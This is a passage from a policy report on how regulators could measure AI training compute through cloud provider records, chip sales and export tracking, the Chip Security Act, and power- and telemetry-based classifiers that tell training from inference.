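| Llama 4 (2025) | More than 100,000 GPUs | Fast network between Meta's own buildings |
| INTELLECT-1, Protocol Model 8B and Consilience 40B (largest internet pretraining runs as of December 2025) | 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations | Public internet |
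| DiLoCoX (2025) | 107 billion weights, only partly trained | 1 Gbps |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion weights | 2–5 Gbps between four US regions |
| GeoTrain (2026) | Six GPUs | 0.1–2 Gbps between two clouds |

*DiLoCoX* (2025) has the most parameters of the low-communication runs, but Clark (2025) notes in *Import AI 418* that its developers only partially trained the model. *GeoTrain* (2026) is tiny, but it is the clearest case of one job running on two providers' clouds, Google's and a research cloud called Nectar.

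Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models of 2025. The compute used in such runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Epoch AI still doubts that they will catch up this decade, because their organizers would struggle to gather enough chips. It thinks existing networks could eventually support runs 50 to 5,000 times larger. Even a 50-fold increase would bring the largest run to about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold.

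Frontier developers have enough chips to train with DiLoCo across competing clouds, but less reason to do so. Each learner holds a full copy of the model, so every provider would have to host and protect the developer's most valuable asset.

### A model split among three providers

Suppose a law requires a report on any model whose training takes 10²⁶ operations or more. A developer trains one model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, split equally among three cloud providers.

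| Company | Work | Operations | Relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | Pretraining | 5 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
| Provider B | Reinforcement learning | 5 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
| Provider C | Generating synthetic data | 5 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
| Developer | All three | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150% |

If the duty falls only on providers, nobody reports the model. Each provider's share of the work is well below the threshold and would not look unusual, since 100,000 H100e running at a quarter of their peak rate would finish it in about 12 days. The developer knows the total and would have to report if the duty applied to it.

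The outcome is the same if the providers host three parts of a single low-communication run, though the split would probably waste some compute. If the efficiency loss that Epoch AI cites grows steadily with the number of learners, a three-way split would produce a model about as good as one from a conventional run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is still above the threshold.

If only providers must report, a developer with k providers can use almost k times the threshold to train a model without triggering a report. For OpenAI, which has five known suppliers, that is almost 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Lowering the providers' threshold from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁵ would ensure that at least one of the five had to report any training run of 10²⁶ operations or more, since five parts each below 2 × 10²⁵ cannot add up to 10²⁶. But that report would not reveal the total, and the rule would also cover any customer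 that trained on about 1,300 H100e for a year.

Three unrelated models of 5 × 10²⁵ operations each would look much the same to the providers as one model trained with the same total compute, though no report would be due. Adding up the providers' figures shows that a customer has used enough compute to cross the threshold, but establishing whether a single model used that much requires information from the developer.

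### What adding up requires

Providers must first be able to tell when they share a customer. A developer may sign one contract itself, another through a subsidiary and a third through its parent company, so the records need an identifier for the whole corporate group. That identifier must also be updated after mergers, such as SpaceX's acquisition of xAI. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) adds that a company should not be able to avoid the rules by classifying its use of its own chips as internal. Without that provision, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI could be left out of the count.

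Clouds rent from each other, so the same chip can appear in two providers' records under different customers. Each record should show whether the customer is the final user and, for resold capacity, where the provider got it.

The figures also need a common unit other than chip-hours, because chips differ in speed. At a quarter of peak speed, 5 × 10²⁵ operations take about 11 million hours on GB200s but 43 million on Trainium2s. H100 equivalents put GPUs, TPUs and Trainium on one scale of peak speed, but do not account for the share of that peak a developer achieves. For the two chips in *MemX*, a count based on peak speed would misstate their relative contributions by a factor of about 1.6.

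Operations performed is the better unit for a threshold in total operations because it accounts for the fraction of peak performance that the chips achieve. That fraction matters a great deal near a threshold. If a regulator knew only the chip-hours in the three-provider example and assumed 15% to 35% of peak instead of 25%, its estimate would range from 0.9 × 10²⁶ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so it could not be sure that the model had crossed the threshold.

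The total also depends on the period it covers. Pretraining might end months before reinforcement learning begins, so separate quarterly totals could each fall below the threshold. A longer period includes both stages but also more unrelated work. About 6,400 H100e running for a year at a quarter of peak perform 10²⁶ operations, regardless of what they are used for. Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could do as much in two days. A yearly total per customer can therefore help identify large developers, but it can't show which of their models crossed a threshold. For that, the count should run from the start of work on a model to its completion, and the developer would have to label its jobs by model.

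Finally, the rule must specify which stages count. A regulator could include the trial runs that Epoch AI leaves out of its figures for final training runs, but many trials inform several models, and the regulator would need a way to divide them. Reinforcement learning raises a similar question, because generating answers is technically inference even when its only purpose is training. If generation takes four times as much compute as the updates, as in INTELLECT-2, the three-provider example comes out as follows:

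| What the rule counts | Total operations | Report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning updates | 6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Pretraining and all reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes, just |
| All of these and synthetic data | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

All the providers and the developer have to follow the same rule, or their totals will not match even if every figure is accurate.

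A developer might also split its work deliberately to avoid a duty on providers. To providers, this could look like ordinary use of several clouds, which developers choose because of price or a shortage of chips. Adding up compute by customer works whatever the motive, but it requires knowing who the customer is, and Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of the information that providers routinely collect. They suggest borrowing the checks that banks make on high-risk clients, which include finding out who ultimately owns or controls a company. Few customers need enough compute to train a frontier model, so providers could check each of them thoroughly.

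## What chip sales records show

A few vendors supply almost all AI chips, so their sales records are the most complete count of the hardware. These records are also the furthest removed in the supply chain from the developers that end up using the chips.

### From the invoice to the cluster

A vendor records a sale when it delivers the chips, often to a server assembler. Several more steps must follow before a developer can use them, and the vendor is not involved in most of those steps.

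| Event | Record it creates | Does the vendor have this record? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor delivers chips to an assembler | The vendor's invoice | Yes |
| The assembler delivers finished racks to the owner | The assembler's invoice | Only if the assembler shares it |
| The owner installs the racks and switches them on | The operator's log | Only if the operator shares it |
| The owner rents the capacity to a developer | A cloud contract | Not normally |
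| The developer starts a training run | The developer's job log | No |

Vendors often know the final buyer, but that buyer can later sell the chips, lease them to another cloud or move them to another country. None of these changes would appear on the original invoice.

Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 despite US export controls, though the number is very uncertain. Nvidia's accounts would record these chips as ordinary sales to buyers elsewhere, so they would give the correct world total but the wrong split between countries.

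### How the installation delay affects estimates

A sales record gives the date of delivery, but a regulator interested in training needs to know when the chips began to run. Epoch AI's models assume a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. If the world's stock of chips grows by a factor g each year and every chip takes L years to install, the share of sold chips that are running is

running share = g^(−L).

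This matters a great deal because the stock has been growing fast, at a rate of about 2.8-fold a year in the second half of 2025. The table assumes that the stock triples each year and that vendors have sold 20 million H100e, roughly the total at the end of 2025.

| Delay | Share running | Capacity running (H100e) | Overestimate from counting every chip sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 87% | 17.4 million | 15% |
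| One quarter | 76% | 15.2 million | 32% |
| Two quarters | 58% | 11.5 million | 73% |

The shortest and longest delays give results almost 6 million H100e apart, about as much compute as the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. In a market that grew by only 10% a year, the same range of delays would change the result by less than four percentage points.

The formula also works reasonably well for a single company. Google's holdings grew about 3.7-fold in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 69% of them were running in December. A uniform delay of about three and a half months would produce that share.

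A constant delay between the sale of chips and their operation makes the estimate of running capacity too high but leaves its growth rate unchanged. If the delay changes, the estimated growth rate is wrong too. Suppose that sales triple the stock of chips in a year while the typical delay falls from two quarters to one. Running capacity then grows almost fourfold (3 × 3^0.25 ≈ 3.9), but an estimate based only on sales would show it tripling. The delay can change this quickly, as it did at CoreWeave in 2025.

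Epoch AI's headline figures leave out finished chips that vendors have not yet sold, which creates a smaller error in the other direction.

### Chips that their designers keep

Google and Amazon don't sell most of their TPUs and Trainium chips. They design the chips, install most of them in their own data centres and rent out access. DeepMind gets more TPUs without an invoice from Google, and Anthropic rents Trainium chips under a cloud contract, not a purchase order.

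Google had TPUs equivalent to about 3.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, equivalent to about 0.9 million H100s. Together, these chips made up a little under a quarter of all the AI computing capacity that vendors had sold or deployed.

Their share of frontier developers' compute is probably higher. If three-quarters of DeepMind's chips were TPUs, as in Google's fleet as a whole, it was using about 1.2 million H100e of TPUs. Anthropic was using another 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium. Together, these make up about 30% of the 6.1 million H100e that the five leading developers used, not counting the TPUs that Anthropic rented. The share would have been 45% if DeepMind and Anthropic had used no Nvidia chips. A reasonable estimate is therefore a third or somewhat more.

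TPUs do have a sales record one step earlier, when Broadcom supplies them to Google. Epoch AI uses Broadcom's revenue from these sales to estimate how many TPUs Google has. A regulator could get a good count by asking Broadcom for its delivery records, but almost every entry would list Google as the buyer, whether the chips went to DeepMind, Anthropic or Google Search. Some TPUs will also appear in ordinary sales records because Google has recently sold TPU systems to outside customers.

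Google probably has much better information. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet tracks the location of its TPUs across all its data centres to protect against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. A government that wanted records of custom chips would have to get them from the companies that run the clouds.

### Following chips after the sale

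Export licensing is the oldest way to extend a vendor's records. An exporter collects a statement of who will use the product and where, and the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can hold the parties to it. But the buyer supplies the information, so it can be false. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes enforcement cases that involved front companies, false end-user statements and ownership structures meant to hide the real recipient. In one, the software company Cadence Design Systems sold chip-design tools to a customer that BIS described as an alias of a Chinese military university. Cadence paid $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures.

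A BIS rule from January 2025, still in force, added reporting requirements and a customer vetting form for advanced chips. It puts much of the burden on the factories that make and package the chips. These factories usually sell to chip designers, who are even further removed from the AI developer than the designers' own customers.

Even an honest end-user statement has limited value for attribution, because the end user may be the cloud provider, whose tenants can change after the export. Sales within the United States need no export licence, so end-user statements do not cover the Abilene, Memphis and Indiana campuses.

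A registry of chip transfers would cover domestic sales too. Each chip would have an identifier, and the seller would report every change of owner. For Abilene, the registry would list Nvidia, then the assembler, then Oracle. OpenAI would appear only if the law treated a lease of computing power as a transfer. Oracle would then have to report the lease, so the information would come from a cloud provider rather than a chip vendor. A registry would also depend on owners to report resales, and those who divert chips have a strong incentive not to.

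Location verification is meant to reduce this dependence by getting evidence from the chip itself. In the version that uses pings, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places narrows the area. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

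Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of NVIDIA's location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not the Stargate buildings at Abilene from the neighbouring ones that Microsoft took over. Even a perfect location would not identify the user of a rented chip.

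Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use the tool. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the resulting records are used in BIS audits. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

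The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Even if all of them were GB200s, they would provide only about 250,000 H100e, or a little over 1% of what vendors had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The signed reports it relies on work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News. Most of the chips at Colossus 1 are older than these.

### The Chip Security Act

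The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for advanced chips that leave the United States. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two related bills. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law, though Congress had not released the final text as of December 4.

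The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a passage that accepts periodic on-site audits or inventories as one such mechanism. Pings are another option, and Commerce would choose. The Act could therefore produce a continuous record of chip locations or little more than an occasional inventory. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, also objects that the text does not require surprise visits. This is a good objection, because an owner with notice could hide chips that should not be there or borrow replacements for missing ones.

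Supporters of the bill argue that the government does not know where the chips go. Dorsey (2026) makes this case in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and notes that developers have already demonstrated ping-based verification on H100s. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, argues that verification would let BIS approve more exports because its small staff could focus on suspicious cases. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology also back the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, though they could presumably gain business from it.

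Vendors have made two main objections. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia has also insisted that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly rules these out.

The claim that tracking is infeasible looks weak. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. But the H100 demonstration, Google's reported tracking of TPUs and Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence also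 suggest that tracking is feasible. It is less clear that tracking would withstand a determined smuggler, because a well-resourced adversary might be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted location, according to Voltgrid News.

Several other measures deal with the same trade:

- The AI Overwatch Act, also due to join the defence bill, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
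- The MATCH Act, the third bill in the package, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.
- The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a whistleblower program for smuggling. The Senate passed it unanimously, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026).
- Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect.

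Foster's plan would come closest to identifying users, because it covers how chips are operated and not just where they are sold or located. But the operator at Abilene is Oracle, not the AI developer using the chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the three bills in the defence package, wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The Chip Security Act is designed to provide that information, but it would not identify the developers that use chips inside the United States.

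### What vendor records are good for

Vendor records are most useful for setting an upper limit on total capacity. Developers can train only on chips that have been made, so cumulative sales limit their combined capacity, provided that the count includes custom chips, unsold stock, and chips from Chinese vendors. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI, but it has no duty to show its records to an American regulator.

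The records can also help find unreported clusters, but only if they list individual deliveries. A developer that wanted to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at a quarter of peak speed would need about 26,000 H100e. That is about 0.13% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, far too little to notice by subtracting reported capacity from total sales. The double counting that Epoch AI corrected in April was nearly 40 times as large. But a list of deliveries would show the cluster as about 140 racks of 72 GB200s. If the buyer didn't appear in any cloud provider's or developer's report, a regulator would have good reason to ask what the racks were for.

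Vendors sometimes learn who the tenants are. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a report in The Information that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia has not published the requirement, and the report covers neoclouds, not the hyperscalers that supply most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute. The lists also describe what a cloud company expects before its chips arrive, so a list from when xAI bought the chips for Colossus 1 would not have included Anthropic.

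## What a cloud provider can see of its customers' training

A cloud provider knows more about its customers' training than a chip vendor does, because it tracks which customer has which machines, and for how long, in order to bill them. It also measures power, temperature and network traffic to keep its machines working. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, describes these records using providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers in 2023 and 2024.

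### What providers record

| Kind of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, billing address, bank details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
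| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | – |

Billing records are the most reliable, because the provider allocates the machines itself. Identity records are less reliable, though they are better for very large customers. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve negotiations with a sales team.

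Providers normally cannot see a customer's code, training data or model weights. Their usual terms let them look at customer data only to keep a cluster working or when the law compels them. Some also sell confidential computing, in which the hardware hides code and data even from the provider.

A provider also doesn't know what the computing is for unless the customer states a purpose. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests comparing the stated purpose with public records of the customer's business. Unusually heavy use by a biology laboratory, for example, would be a reason to ask questions. The paper rates the method's effectiveness as low because a front company can claim a business that needs a lot of compute. The method would also reveal little about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose business includes both training and inference.

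### Bare machines, whole campuses and resellers

How much a provider can see depends on what it rents out. Many customers rent virtual machines, which run on a layer of the provider's software called a hypervisor. The provider can use the hypervisor to measure how busy each machine is. If the customer rents bare machines instead, it installs all the software itself. The provider still has its billing records, controls the network, and can measure power from outside the machine, but any readings from the chips pass through software that the customer controls.

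One remedy is for the chips to sign their own measurements. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), this would give more confidence that a report came from those chips.

When one customer rents a whole campus, the customer is easy to identify, but the bills reveal less about how it uses the chips. When a customer rents machines for each job, the provider's records show roughly when the job started and ended. A tenant with a multi-year lease pays for the same chips every month, whether it uses them for training, experiments or inference, so the provider needs power and network measurements to detect changes in use. At Abilene, Oracle can take those measurements because it operates the machines. The joint venture that owns the buildings probably knows little more than the rent and the electricity use.

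When a customer resells compute, the provider cannot see who uses it but can still measure how much it sold. CoreWeave, for example, can count the chip-hours that Microsoft buys, whoever ends up using them. Egan and Heim therefore propose that, where relevant, providers look into anyone to whom their customers sublet compute.

### From chip-hours to a limit on training compute

A provider can turn its billing records into an estimate of the operations a customer could have performed, a method Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. Suppose a customer rents 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit peak. If the chips average 40% of that rate, the total is

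100,000 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

This is about 30 times the EU's threshold. But it covers everything the customer did on those chips, so it is an upper bound on the compute used there for any one model. The table shows how much the answer depends on facts that are not in the bill.

| Assumption | Operations |
|---|---|
| All chips run at their full 8-bit speed | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
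| All chips run at their full 16-bit speed | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
| The chips average 40% of their 16-bit speed | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| As above, but half the work is inference | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| As above, and final training runs take a tenth of the rest | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

Only the top row is a strict maximum. A developer could exceed the figures in the other rows by using 8-bit arithmetic or achieving more than 40% of peak. The bottom two rows use the shares that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI. Egan and Heim assumed much less experimentation, with total development compute at two to four times that of the training run. On that assumption, and if no compute went to inference, the final run in this example would have used 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

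If the customer did only one final run, even the bottom row is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The provider cannot tell from the bill whether the run passed a threshold of 10²⁶. All these figures leave out any training the customer did on another provider's chips.

The provider could replace the assumed 40% with a measurement. AI chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute, though reading them may require the vendor's software. Power draw is a rougher guide because it rises with the chips' workload, but not in strict proportion. Neither measurement alone can distinguish training from inference.

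Compute accounting is most useful for deciding which customers to look at more closely, but the cut-off has to be low enough. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% of peak speed, to perform 10²⁶ operations. With the H100 peak speed used in this report, about 38,000 would be enough for the same duration and utilization. A provider that checked only customers with 60,000 or more would miss some that could reach 10²⁶ operations.

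### Telling training from inference

Workload classification means inferring from a customer's pattern of use what kind of job it is running. The simplest clue is the order itself, since a customer that asks for tens of thousands of chips on one fast network probably intends to train a large model. Heim and colleagues expected such training to keep the chips busy at a fairly constant rate, produce regular patterns of traffic between machines, and exchange little data with the internet.

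Training's power draw looks less steady from one second to the next. In each step, the chips calculate at high power and then draw less while they exchange results, so the power rises and falls about once a second. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) also describes larger drops, with a facility's power falling from nearly full to 20–25% within seconds and recovering just as fast. The power drawn by inference also varies, but at random.

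Developers once tended to use more precise arithmetic for training than for inference, but they now train large models with 8-bit numbers too, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against relying on precision to distinguish them. A more direct sign of training would be repeated changes to the weights in a chip's memory, which training requires. The report estimated that a way to monitor these changes could be ready in less than three years.

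Heim and colleagues cite early tests in which classifiers were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. But they caution that researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Three studies went further, each measuring at a different distance from the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from the chip itself. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole facility.

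| Study | Measurements | Test data | Result without disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with up to eight GPUs at a time | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Electric current, 10 million times a second | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
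| Kimpson and colleagues | Facility power, at least twice a second | Simulated five-minute recordings | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |

Rahman and Tajdari's method is the easiest for a provider to adopt, because the readings are available on Nvidia's data centre GPUs and taking them does not slow the customer's work. But it misclassified about 3% of non-training samples as training. Each sample lasted 30 seconds, so at that rate a GPU running only inference would set off about 88 false alarms a day. A provider could reduce them by combining many samples, unless an inference job consistently looked like training.

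The researchers also tried to defeat their own detector over five rounds, using 20 types of disguise such as mixing training with inference, slowing down the chips or imitating cryptocurrency mining. The detector did worst against attackers who knew how it worked, catching between 43% and 87% of their training when it had not seen their particular method before. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs, which is closer to what a frontier developer would do. These figures assume that the customer cannot falsify the readings. That assumption is reasonable for virtual machines, but not for bare-metal machines without secure hardware.

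A probe on the power cable avoids this problem, though someone has to install and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, which cut training speed by 28–69%. Their detector, trained on other disguises, still caught at least 99% of the training under three of the four. The hardest to detect combined decoy inference with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights. The detector caught 48–88% of that training, or at least 98% with an added rule based on a brief dip in power when the weights change. Because LoRA adapts a finished model, this weakness matters less for frontier pretraining. A more serious limitation is that all the recordings came from one chip running models with 4 to 21 billion weights.

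The facility meter would suit a provider that has rented out a whole campus, because it needs no access to the machines. Kimpson and colleagues' detector looks for the once-a-second cycle of training and follows it as its frequency drifts. They tried eight ways of hiding the training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective. At its strongest, this variation hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the detector still detected 87% of the runs over a full day.

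In a test with a very small language model, training with that disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same result. If the penalty were the same for a frontier model, the customer with 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations would get a model only as good as one trained without the disguise on about 1.6 × 10²⁶.

Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real facility and built their own model of inference. Inference in large batches can have a regular cycle that looks like training. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also smooth out training's cycle, and an operator might install them just to protect the grid. The verifier could respond by putting a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

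OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced that they train on rented chips, so the harder task for a provider is finding out how much of their compute goes to training. None of these tests measured that for a mixed cluster of frontier size. Detecting training is more useful for finding an unknown customer that claims to run only inference.

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. Most of the compute used to train INTELLECT-2 went into generating answers, so a perfect classifier might label 80% of the training run as inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as models use more compute for inference.

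### Know-your-customer checks

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require cloud providers to check their largest AI customers, much as banks check theirs. One motive was a gap in US export controls, which restricted selling advanced chips to China but not renting out the same chips through the cloud. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers, partly because it could push those customers towards other suppliers. They argued that a provider can limit or end a rental at any time, while a government cannot recall a chip after export.

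The duties would apply to customers above a threshold in total operations, which providers would calculate from chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then reviewing the level regularly. For each customer above the threshold, a provider would have to:

- identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately control it or own at least 25%, and check the details against government registries;
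- ask for a general description of what the compute is for;
- monitor overall use for changes, such as signs of training by a customer that had declared only inference;
- share information with other providers to catch customers that split their work;
- report high-risk customers to the government, and keep records of the compute it provided or refused.

Since a customer's total grows over time, Egan and Heim recommend warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would cut off a customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the customer with 100,000 H100s would trigger the 50% warning after about 14 days, the 80% warning after 23 and the cut-off after 29. The six days between the last warning and the cut-off are not long to investigate a complicated ownership structure, so it would be better for the provider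 to start investigating when the customer places the order.

The suggested signs of high risk include links to countries of concern, unclear funding and requests for much more compute than current leading models need. The last sign would also apply to many legitimate developers, because each new generation of frontier models tends to use more compute than the one before.

Egan and Heim also recommend substantial fines for deliberate violations, a specialist unit in the Commerce Department and possibly rewards for whistleblowers. They base these recommendations on the history of banking. US regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, although customers also became more evasive.

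Cost is a common objection to such schemes. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that compliance with financial crime rules cost US financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. A compute scheme would cover far fewer customers, each with a very large bill. At $2 per chip-hour, the customer in the example would pay about $430 million, so an investigation that cost $430,000 would add 0.1% to that bill. But building and maintaining a workload classifier is a fixed cost, which would be a greater burden for a small provider. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that new duties could strengthen the hyperscalers' position, and suggest that public agencies help with standards and open-source tools.

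*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an argument by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that know-your-customer rules for clouds conflict with privacy law. Heim and colleagues reply that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals and put fewer limits on data about companies. This is a good answer for chip-hours but only a partial one for identity checks, because Egan and Heim's list includes the home addresses and birth dates of owners and key staff. Still, companies often have to give their banks the same details, and a high threshold would keep the number of people affected small.

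### Providers as regulators' intermediaries

Heim and colleagues extended the idea in 2024, proposing that providers take on four roles as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They based the proposal on other industries where companies help enforce the law, such as airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse boarding when the rules require it.

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues |
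|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models, data and buildings from theft and attack | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-resourced experts |
| Record keeper | Keeps information about customers and their use of compute | Highly feasible |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are, what kind of work they do and how much compute it takes | Likely feasible for large jobs, but not for details of code or data |
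| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules | Highly feasible for a whole account, but not for a single model |

Verification would begin with the customer declaring what it planned to run. The provider would compare this declaration with the results of automated classification and investigate any mismatch. Developers would still have to report to the government themselves, and the provider's records would serve as a check on those reports.

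Providers could keep most records themselves until a government authority made a lawful request for them, and report unprompted only in specified cases, such as a very large training run or a suspected violation. This would protect trade secrets better than a central database of every developer's chip-hours.

Usage data would not be enough to answer some questions, such as whether a developer had run a particular safety test. Confidential computing could eventually let a developer prove this without revealing its code, but Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

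Many providers are not neutral, which is a serious weakness. Microsoft has close financial ties to OpenAI, and Amazon has them to Anthropic. In each partnership, both companies gain from rapid progress, so they have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. The problem is worse when the provider and developer are one company, as at Google and SpaceX. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection, direct inspections and possibly licences for providers. They also suggest limiting the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude.

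A provider that competes with its tenant has an incentive to use what it sees of the tenant's training to its own advantage. SpaceX trains its own models on the campus where it rents chips to Anthropic, and Google, which runs DeepMind, also rents chips to Anthropic. Such a provider could tell from power and network data when its rival had started a large training run. A law that required more detailed monitoring would also need to keep the results from the provider's own AI developers.

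Outside auditors could help with both problems. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", in which an auditor uses a provider's allocation logs, bills and usage data to check how many operations it has supplied to each customer. They designed the audits to enforce a possible export control limiting how much compute foreign clouds could sell to non-US customers. They rate the method as moderately effective but relatively invasive, and suggest applying it only to heavy users in high-risk countries. Audits limited in this way would not cover Abilene or Memphis, though a domestic law could use the same procedure. The US government does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

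Audits of a single provider would miss a customer that splits its work among several, so Avellar and Grunewald also recommend a platform for sharing information, like those banks use against fraud. US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. But Egan and Heim see a precedent in cybersecurity, where US authorities have said that well-designed sharing of threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

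Strict rules in one country could drive customers to another. Both proposals treat this risk as serious and call for international standards. Heim and colleagues also discuss making access to advanced chips conditional on adopting the rules, but warn that this could damage the US chip industry. A frontier developer currently has few places to move, because most of the world's AI supercomputer performance is in the United States. A customer that needs only a few thousand chips could move much more easily, and larger customers will have more options as other countries build more data centres.

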